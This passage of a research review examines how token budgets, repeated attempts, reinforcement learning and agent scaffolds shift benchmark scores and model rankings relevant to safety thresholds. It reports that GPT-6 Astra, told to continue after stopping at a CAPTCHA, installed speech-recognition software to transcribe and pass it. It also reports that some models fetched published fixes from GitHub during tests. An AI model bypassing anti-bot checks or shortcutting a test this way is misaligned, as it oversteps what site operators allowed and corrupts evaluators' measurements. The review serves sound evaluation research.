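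The models and budgets also limit what can be concluded from the experiment about safety testing. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because a cap on output may not limit their internal reasoning. The largest cap was a sixteenth of the 64,000 output tokens that some evaluators allow for a single hard exam question, and tests in which models use tools often run to millions of tokens.

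### Large token budgets and frontier models

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also reused the Institute's data from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models and the largest budget to 100 million tokens. The models came out between April 2025 and April 2026.

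The six models in the main experiment all used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the context became too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points the answer had earned). In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. On most benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

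The table compares scores at the top of the usual range of budgets with scores at the study's own limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
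| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the most generous evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens, so the study less than doubled the budget. On HealthBench, it multiplied the budget by more than 600 and still found almost no gain. McFadyen and colleagues caution that another scaffold might make better use of the extra tokens.

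A gain of 12 points could carry a model across a fixed threshold. Gains also differed greatly between models, so the interaction between model and budget was large. The average gain was 11.7 points on FrontierMath, with a spread of 11.0, and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10.4. However, the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

Two models swap ranks only if their curves cross. McFadyen and colleagues emphasise that the curves spread apart. Newer models usually finished with higher scores, and on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and a set of 71 hacking challenges they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. But correlations in the paper's appendix imply that some of the curves crossed before they spread apart.

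The six models compared on TerminalBench make 15 pairs, and in at least three of them the older model was ahead at some small token budget but behind at 10 million tokens. This follows from two Kendall correlations. The correlation between a model's release date and its final score is 0.867, so the newer model must have finished ahead in 14 pairs, since (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867. The correlation between release date and the budget at which a model first passed a score of 5% is −0.467, so the older model passed 5% first in four pairs. The older model can have finished ahead in at most one of those four, which leaves at least three pairs whose order reversed.

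The same calculation gives at least four crossings on FrontierMath, at least two on Humanity's Last Exam and at least a dozen among the 45 pairs of models on the hacking challenges. These crossings may be trivial, because the older model's lead may have been tiny. They happened at or above the point where the first model passed 5%, which on FrontierMath means about six successes in 120 runs. The correlations are not enough to determine whether any pair changed places at a budget that evaluators normally use. The best summary is that some models swapped places at low budgets and most gaps then widened.

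A widening gap between two models can affect a comparative trigger even if their ranking never reverses. If a policy applies to a model that is "significantly more capable" than its predecessors, a new model might fall short of that margin with one million tokens and exceed it with ten million. The study's largest budgets were also too small to measure the models' full hacking ability. All ten models tested on the 71 challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, as were three of the five models that attempted a simulated attack on a company network, at the limit of 100 million.

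Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each was correct and by 9.3 points when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models could not succeed by trying every option. Hackers usually get such feedback automatically, but people following a laboratory protocol may not, and a score obtained with feedback would then overstate how much the model helps them.

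### Losing accuracy with longer reasoning

More tokens can also make a model's answers worse. If this happens to one model but not another, their order may change at high budgets, and the largest budget will not produce the best performance from both.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson report 1,193 cases in which a model answered correctly under a low token cap and incorrectly under a higher one, having finished its answer both times. They count pairs of runs, so a problem that a model solved at 512 tokens and failed at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 would count three times. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three companies' servers, produced 712 of the cases. That fits the earlier suspicion that small differences in how providers ran the models explain many of these changes. Switching between companies cannot explain all of them, however, because LLaMA-3.3 70B produced 297 while running with a single provider.

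The Institute's curves can't show this kind of loss, because a run counts as a success from its first correct answer onward. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, using only the first or the last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

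The appropriate scoring rule depends on who is using the model. If a user can recognise a correct answer, later mistakes do no harm, and it is reasonable to count a task as solved when any answer is correct. A novice who cannot judge the answers is more likely to act on the last one, so scoring only that answer may suit this case better. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a second model could often pick out the best answer on some benchmarks, which would let even a novice recover some of the correct answers that came before a wrong last one.

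### Repeated attempts and reinforcement learning

The longest-running dispute about reversals concerns pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. It began with models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

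*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

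Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, without adding new ones. They tested several other explanations, including that a base model given so many attempts might reach the right number by luck. To check this, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same pattern.

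Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model came out ahead only because training had made the trained model's answers less varied. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still led when both had many attempts. The result also depended on the type of training, since a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

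The replies mostly accept that pass@k often falls at large k but disagree about what the fall means. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute it to excessive training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. If a model succeeds on one attempt in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost exactly 1, so more training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256. It can still narrow the range of approaches the model tries, which may prevent it from solving other problems.

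Yuan and colleagues' own training run fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A net fall can hide gains, since the model also learned to solve some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

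Some of those gains may be luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If the trained model then solved the problem, it would wrongly look newly solvable. The second experiment is more persuasive. Training only on problems the model had not yet solved raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. This suggests that the reversal comes from how developers usually apply reinforcement learning and that they could avoid it.

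Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model solves on fewer than 10% of attempts but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of training groups of eight attempts will contain no success, so the problem provides little or no training signal. Training on easier problems also changes the whole model and can make the rare correct approach even rarer. Zhou proposes keeping the model close to its base version on such problems, and reports that this improved both pass@1 and performance at large k compared with ordinary training.

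By 2026 researchers were debating when such reversals occur rather than whether they do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training mainly improves performance on tasks that the base model can already do but may produce new abilities on tasks at the edge of its competence. The dispute is still unresolved, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Yang's reanalysis of nine pairs of models also showed that the statistical evidence is less uniform than the published curves suggest.

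A developer that releases a base model and a trained version as open models might safety-test only the trained one because it scores higher on a single attempt. But someone who can check results automatically and pay for hundreds of attempts might get more from the base model. The experiments used mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, so it is unknown whether this holds for dangerous tasks.

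The AI Security Institute's data provide limited evidence about repeated attempts by frontier models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. This differs from the usual pass@k, in which every attempt gets the full budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the split budget.

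On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting the token budget into ten short runs instead of using it on one long run. Splitting the budget therefore tends to narrow the gap between them. In the reinforcement learning dispute, too, the model that does better on one attempt gains less from many. The cause may be different here, because a model that already solves most tasks in one long run has less left to gain, and dividing the budget can leave each run too short.

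### Applying the results to frontier models

Experiments that change one setting at a time can show clearly that the setting caused a reversal, but they give a poor estimate of how common reversals are, because the researcher chooses which settings to include. qwen3-14b won eight of Parupudi's 26 configurations, and six of those eight used numbered options. It might well have won more if Parupudi had tested two numbered formats instead of one.

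The small-model results carry over to frontier models to different degrees. The effect of prompt format may shrink as models get better at following instructions, but Parupudi tested only open models and does not claim that the effect sizes apply to closed ones. The reversal on GSM8K happened between 256 and 512 tokens, far below any budget for a serious test of dangerous capabilities. The mechanism behind the reinforcement learning results is more general, because any training that concentrates a model on its usual successes could have the same effect. But outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on a closed model unless its developer gives them access to the base version.

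McFadyen and colleagues studied the right kind of model at realistic budgets, but they used one scaffold and models from only two companies. Because every model attempted the same tasks several times, their runs could be used to test for reversals. The test would compare each pair of models task by task at several budgets, to see whether one was reliably ahead at a low budget and the other at a high one. The 12 FrontierMath problems would reveal only very large differences. The 71 hacking challenges and the benchmarks with about 100 tasks would be more informative.

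Published scores are a poor substitute for such a test. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 57 omitted the limit on turns. A developer who uses such scores to argue that a new model is no more capable than a rival's usually cannot tell whether the two models had the same budget. For decisions about safety thresholds, McFadyen and colleagues recommend running the models under the same protocol across the same wide range of budgets, or explicitly accounting for any differences.

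## Experiments that vary scaffolds and tools

Changing the scaffold alters several conditions at once: the instructions, the tools, the feedback after an error, and the rule that ends the run. The cause of a change in score is therefore harder to find than when researchers vary one setting. But evaluators usually have to choose between whole scaffolds, because they use ready-made ones. The experiments below tested the same models on the same tasks in several scaffolds, and their results seem to conflict. In one, changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by 28 points, while in another it usually made about as much difference as running the same test twice.

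### Web research in three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds after publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The plan gave each model three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2.

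ReAct is a plain loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes a plan, carries it out and judges the answer, then repeats the process if the answer falls short. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it. The table shows the share of Level 2 attempts that succeeded. The Claude figures exclude attempts that ended in a fault between Anthropic's service and its client software.

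| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |

Opus shows the largest swing, 28 points between ReAct and planner-actor-rater. That figure excludes 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in the better scaffold, which ended because of the fault. If those attempts count as failures, Opus scores 70% in that scaffold and the swing is 14 points. The fault tended to occur after the software had shortened a long conversation, so the lost attempts were probably harder than average, and the true swing likely lies between 14 and 28 points.

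The models' ranking also changes with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 7 points in ReAct and trails it by 4 in planner-then-executor. Opus trails GPT-5.5 by 21 points in ReAct and leads it by 6 in planner-actor-rater, but it stays behind if the faulty attempts count as failures. Leads of 4 and 6 points on 86 questions are too small to establish a reversal. There is much stronger evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, because a statistical model in which each scaffold helps every model equally fits the data significantly worse (*p* < 0.0001).

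Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On Level 2, however, Opus's score varied more across scaffolds than Sonnet's, which varied by 22 points, or Haiku's, which varied by 26. But the ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the others. It had no text editor, and it gave the model an interactive web browser instead of a search tool. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as Starace predicted. So the prediction may have failed more because of how the Claude models handled the browser than because of the design of the loop. Gemini, also a frontier model, still differed by 11 points between those two scaffolds, so strong models can be sensitive to the scaffold even when the tools are the same.

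### A change of scaffold compared with a rerun

Scores vary somewhat even when the same test is repeated, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences between reruns. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench, in three scaffolds: OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. They separated the 45 hardest tasks from the rest, of which they could score 445.

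Rerunning changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Four of the models also ran on the larger set, which gave twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero.

Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ranked in that order in every scaffold. On the hard tasks, Opus 5.5 always came first and Qwen3.6 last, but some models between them changed places. In two runs in mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 both times. This apparent reversal could be due to chance, because the gaps are about 10 percentage points and a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of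 13 points only about half the time.

Two scaffold effects exceed the noise. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. When a response reached the length limit, OpenCode ended the run, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

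Liu and Han also varied the tools within Claude Code, removing the file-editing tools in one test and the command line in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the 45 hard tasks, presumably because it could do the same work with the remaining tools. In early runs that allowed web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, so the researchers discarded those runs and disabled web access.

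In February 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reached a similar result for time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR normally runs models in one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate each action. Critics suspected that models would do better in their developers' own coding agents. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. A fourfold increase in Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. However, METR did not say how large a difference its data could have missed, and its wrappers for Claude Code and Codex were still rough.

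In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models once each on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands software kit. Each model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and Qwen 3.6 Plus beat MiniMax M2.5 by 4 to 10 points in all three. Vats and Golev gave the scaffolds nearly identical instructions, which removed one of the usual differences between them.

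Their more striking finding, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per task solved, is doubtful. Goose's reported count for Qwen 3.6 Plus works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few for a loop that resends the growing conversation to the model every turn. Goose's counter probably omits much of the resent text. In the much larger *Harness-Bench* experiment, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose. Liu and Han, who priced each run from its own token counts, found that the most expensive scaffold cost from under 10% more to four times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

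### Which models change places

In *Harness-Bench* (2026), Yao, Tan and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once on each of 274 tasks that resemble office and software work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in six scaffolds, and either Gemma-4-31B or Qwen3.8-27B came last in all seven. The ranks in between varied more across scaffolds. Kimi-K3, for example, was third in Hermes, with 68.2, and ninth in Claude Code, with 60.0. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the models in second to eighth place in Hermes were only 2.1 points apart, but Kimi-K3's drop of 8.2 points is harder to dismiss.

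Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, also found that rankings were stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. In their task, a model improves another agent's scaffold. The model edits the code, tests its versions within a budget and submits one. Its score is the share of the possible improvement achieved on tasks it has not seen. The study ran five models in two shared scaffolds and in their makers' own scaffolds, with three runs for each condition.

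When the researchers combined results from the two shared scaffolds, seven of the ten pairs of models differed clearly. Claude Opus 5 ranked above all the others and GPT-5.6 Terra below them, and all seven differences held when the researchers ran the improved scaffolds with other target models. Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not differ clearly from one another. By average rank over the four tasks, Sonnet 5 came fourth of five in mini-SWE-agent and second in OpenCode. Rankings also depended on which scaffold the models had to improve. On command-line tasks, Sonnet 5 ranked first with two of the starting scaffolds and Opus 5 ranked first with the third.

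*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a 66-configuration study for the bolder claim that rankings of frontier models reverse across scaffolds. That study, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's own scaffolds with one model each. Its main example comes from 63 hard command-line tasks.

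| Scaffold | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead in PI is significant regardless of how many tasks both models solved. Even if they had solved none in common, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.02. Claude's lead in OpenHands cannot be significant at the 5% level. In the case most favourable to Claude, it alone solved five tasks and GPT-6 Astra alone solved none, and the *p*-value would still be about 0.06. The gap between the models clearly depends on the scaffold, but these figures do not show that Claude is better in OpenHands.

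The other two benchmarks gave mixed results. On 120 general computer tasks, Claude again led only in OpenHands, by 4 points. On 99 professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra led in all four scaffolds, though by less than a point in OpenHands. Li and colleagues ran each task once and acknowledge that they did not measure variation between runs.

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a firmer reversal among small open models. Four models attempted 413 software problems in five scaffolds. On the 411 problems that allow a full comparison, Nemotron-Nano-3-30B solved more than Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent (88 to 62) but fewer in SWE-agent (79 to 101). Both models ran under the same study conditions.

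Nemotron's lead in mini-SWE-agent is statistically significant regardless of how many problems both models solved. Qwen's lead in SWE-agent is significant if both models solved at least about 30 of the same problems. They almost certainly did, because all the models and scaffolds together solved only 199 problems, and two random sets of 101 and 79 drawn from those would share about 40. Zarzycki picked this pair after seeing the results, so some caution is needed. But a separate test for an interaction between model and scaffold, on three models and four scaffolds, gave a *p*-value far below one in a billion.

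Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, also report changes in model rankings, but on only 15 customer-service tasks. They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the τ-bench benchmark. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another, and its score varied by up to 27 points, or four tasks. When they reran Sonnet in an unchanged scaffold, its score rose by 13 points, or two tasks. None of their tests found a statistically significant difference between scaffolds. They present the figures only as estimates, and the results should not count as evidence for or against reversals.

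### Scaffolds tuned to one developer's models

A developer can design its scaffold around its own models and train those models in it. Claude Code and Codex might therefore give their developers' models an advantage in a comparison, but the experiments do not show a consistent one.

Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two benchmarks, by 1 and 3.5 points, but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best score. DeepSeek's own scaffold gave DeepSeek V4 Pro its best result on one benchmark and its worst on the other two. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiment, the model makers' own scaffolds beat OpenCode in ten of twenty comparisons and lost the other ten, and they lost to mini-SWE-agent in thirteen of twenty. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher with Claude Code than with other scaffolds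 on the larger task set, with 90% intervals of roughly 0 to 4 points.

METR suggests that one reason such products do not do better in tests is that people mostly use them interactively, checking the work and answering questions, while a test leaves the model on its own. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so even general scaffolds may suit one company's model better than another's.

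Training can make a model's performance depend more on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. An evaluator who tests such a fine-tuned model in a different scaffold could badly underestimate its capabilities.

Designers can also build a scaffold for models of a certain size. Wang and Huang made Mingbird for models small enough to run on a laptop. These models often stop before producing the required file, so Mingbird checks the working folder and does not accept the task as finished if the checks fail. On 18 tasks, a Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 with Mingbird and 0.27 with the best of three other scaffolds.

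The comparison somewhat favors Mingbird, since Wang and Huang wrote the scaffold and the tasks, ran everything on Windows, and chose rivals designed mainly for large models and Unix-like systems. They also tuned one mechanism on a task included in the test. But Mingbird still led its nearest rival by 0.52 on 18 tasks they had not used in development. When they switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks on these tasks, its score fell by 0.15. A small model that looks harmless in a standard scaffold may therefore be much more capable in one made for it.

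These results matter for comparative triggers because a model does not necessarily perform best in its maker's own scaffold. In Li and colleagues' command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex led Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code by 35 tasks to 31. With each model in its best scaffold, GPT-6 Astra led by 38 to 36. The two comparisons would lead to different conclusions under a policy that required a lead of 5 points.

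### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments. Changes are in percentage points, except for *Harness-Bench* and *HarnessOpt-Bench*, which use partial-credit scores, scaled here to 100.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Largest change within one model | Did the models change order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 86 web-research questions (Level 2) | 28 (Opus), or 20 (Haiku) if faulty attempts count as failures | Yes, but not by significant leads |
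| Liu and Han, larger set | 4 models, 3 scaffolds | 445 software fixes | 9 | No |
| Liu and Han, hard set | 7 models, 3 scaffolds | 45 software fixes | 14 | Only in the middle, possibly by chance |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 50 command-line tasks | 8 | No |
| METR | 2 models, 2 scaffolds each | Time-horizon tasks | Not significant | Not compared |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 274 office and software tasks | 39 for one model, 5 to 10 for the rest | Mostly in the middle |
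| Ursekar and colleagues | 5 models, 3 scaffolds each | 4 sets of scaffold-improvement tasks | 28 | Only among close models |
| Li and colleagues | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 63 command-line tasks | 27 | Yes, but one lead is not significant |
| Zarzycki | 4 models, 5 scaffolds | 413 software fixes | 18 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 4 scaffolds | 15 customer-service tasks | 27 | Too few tasks to tell |

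Small samples explain some of the spread. The largest of many differences is usually inflated by luck, especially when the test has few tasks. If a rerun changes the outcome of 13% of 45 tasks, as in Liu and Han's data, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds will still differ by about 6 points on average. The differences of 0 to 8 points that Vats and Golev found on 50 tasks are in line with noise of that size. But small samples cannot explain Zarzycki's result or the 39-point spread in *Harness-Bench*.

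How well a scaffold works also depends on the kind of task. To fix a fault in a software project, a model can read files, change them and run tests, all from a command line. On GAIA, it also has to find information on the web, so the search tools limit how well it can do. Ursekar and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on GAIA in five ready-made scaffolds, and its score ranged from 17% in mini-SWE-agent to 51% in OpenHands. On questions about office documents, however, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 73% in mini-SWE-agent, more than in any of the other four.

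Scaffolds also differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a data-collection task they designed, in which the model fetches records from an unreliable source and submits a clean set. When the scaffold handled the retries, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, all seven models submitted identical data and got full marks. When the models had to do this themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. Each model made only five attempts, but the difference is too large to be chance. Two studies of the same models could therefore find no gap or an enormous one, depending on what the scaffold does.

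Many of the largest changes in results come from models that cannot use the scaffold's interface correctly. In Zarzycki's experiment, GPT-OSS 20B solved 66 problems in Codex and two in mini-SWE-agent, which accepts a command only if the model writes it in its visible reply. GPT-OSS sometimes produced reasoning but no visible reply. Codex also had a problem, because it told models to make changes with a tool that was missing from the list it gave them. After the first call to the missing tool was refused, GPT-OSS called it again in 91.5% of runs, compared with 7.7% for Qwen.

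A scaffold can halve a model's score while the quality of its finished work stays about the same. Gemma-4-26B-A4B produced a patch for 345 problems in mini-SWE-agent and for 195 in SWE-agent, and about a quarter of the patches passed in each. An evaluator who reads the logs can often fix such failures, as with unreadable replies to a badly chosen prompt. If nobody does, the low score is little guide to how dangerous the model would be in the hands of someone who fixes the scaffold.

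Stronger models run into these obstacles less often, which fits the finding in *Harness-Bench* that models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds. Yao and colleagues reported a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without the outlier Qwen3.8-27B. This held only for average scores. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still varied by 9 points, and that share may matter more to someone who needs a working result.

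A scaffold's weaknesses can hurt even a frontier model's performance on long tasks. On Li and colleagues' command-line tasks, each of which allowed up to eight hours, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so one that hangs can use up the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI. Li and colleagues did not attribute Claude's whole deficit to the missing limit, but they documented a clear case of the problem with Kimi K3 on a shorter task. The same faulty image-editing command hung in both PI and openJiuwen. After five minutes, openJiuwen stopped the command, and Kimi found the mistake. In PI, the command hung until the run ended at its 40-minute deadline with no output.

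Whether these effects reorder two models depends on how close their scores are, as the formula for splitting a score implies. Zarzycki's Nemotron and Qwen differ by just two problems when averaged over mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, so even a modest interaction between model and scaffold would have reversed their order, and the actual interaction was large. In Liu and Han's larger set, the scaffold with the worst effect lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 9 points, but the model stayed ahead of the next one. *HarnessOpt-Bench* and *Harness-Bench* also show that models often change places when their scores are close but mostly keep their order when they are far apart.

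Defects in the evaluator's own engineering are another source of disagreement, and in a table of results they look just like scaffold effects. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR had to rescore some runs because its software had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

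None of these experiments used dangerous-capability tests. Scaffolds can make a large difference on the more realistic of those tests, which take many steps and rely heavily on tools. Such tests also ask for things that a model may hesitate to do. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, and in three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of those scaffolds ended the run there and recorded a failure, while the third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue. After the second such message, GPT-6 Astra installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed it.

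## What public agent leaderboards show about stable rankings and later gains

Controlled experiments can test every model in every scaffold, but they usually include only a few of each. Public leaderboards cover dozens of models in scaffolds built for real work, but many combinations are missing because a full set is expensive or because a developer submitted only its own product. Engineers have also tuned some scaffolds far more than others, sometimes on the benchmark itself. When a model does better in one scaffold than in another, it is often unclear whether that scaffold suits the model or engineers tuned it more.

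### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best source of such data is Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues wrote common test software that can run any scaffold, and collected 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task by one model in one scaffold.

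The runs cost about $40,000, which explains some of the gaps in the data. Claude Opus 4.1 has no result on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, because that test alone would have cost an estimated $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues also left cybersecurity for later, so their data contain nothing close to a dangerous-capability test.

Most benchmarks used a scaffold built for that benchmark, and three also used a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified. Online-Mind2Web had two specialised scaffolds. Claude models scored higher in BrowserUse and OpenAI models scored higher in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and this kind of interaction between model and scaffold can change how models rank.

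Some of the differences come from defects. One scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, contained examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold's results. On the three benchmarks whose logs they examined for obstacles, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved one, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

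### A measure of agreement between scaffolds

The leaderboard has grown since then, and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used it to estimate how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. They analysed 30,859 runs, all but about 900 of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The rest came from Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks from many benchmarks. The main data set has 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

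Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational and psychological testing. Suppose several examiners mark the same students' essays. An examiner who is strict with everyone lowers all the marks without changing the students' order, but one who dislikes a particular student's style can change it. The theory splits the variation in marks into parts with different causes. Each part can be signal or noise, depending on whether it matters for the conclusion somebody wants to draw or could mislead them. A model's unusually good performance in a certain scaffold is signal for a company choosing a complete product, but noise for a regulator who wants to know which of two models is more capable.

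This is the earlier split of a score into model, condition and interaction effects, with tasks added. Instead of estimating each effect separately, Hardy and colleagues estimate how widely each kind of effect varies. Inter-scaffold reliability for a test with *n* tasks is then:

*R* = (*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*n*) / (*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*n* + *V*(model × scaffold) + *V*(rest)/*n*)

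| Term | Meaning | Role in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| *V*(model) | How widely models differ on average, over tasks and scaffolds | Signal, because it appears in every scaffold |
| *V*(model × task) | How much models differ in which tasks suit them | Signal here, because both scaffolds use the same tasks |
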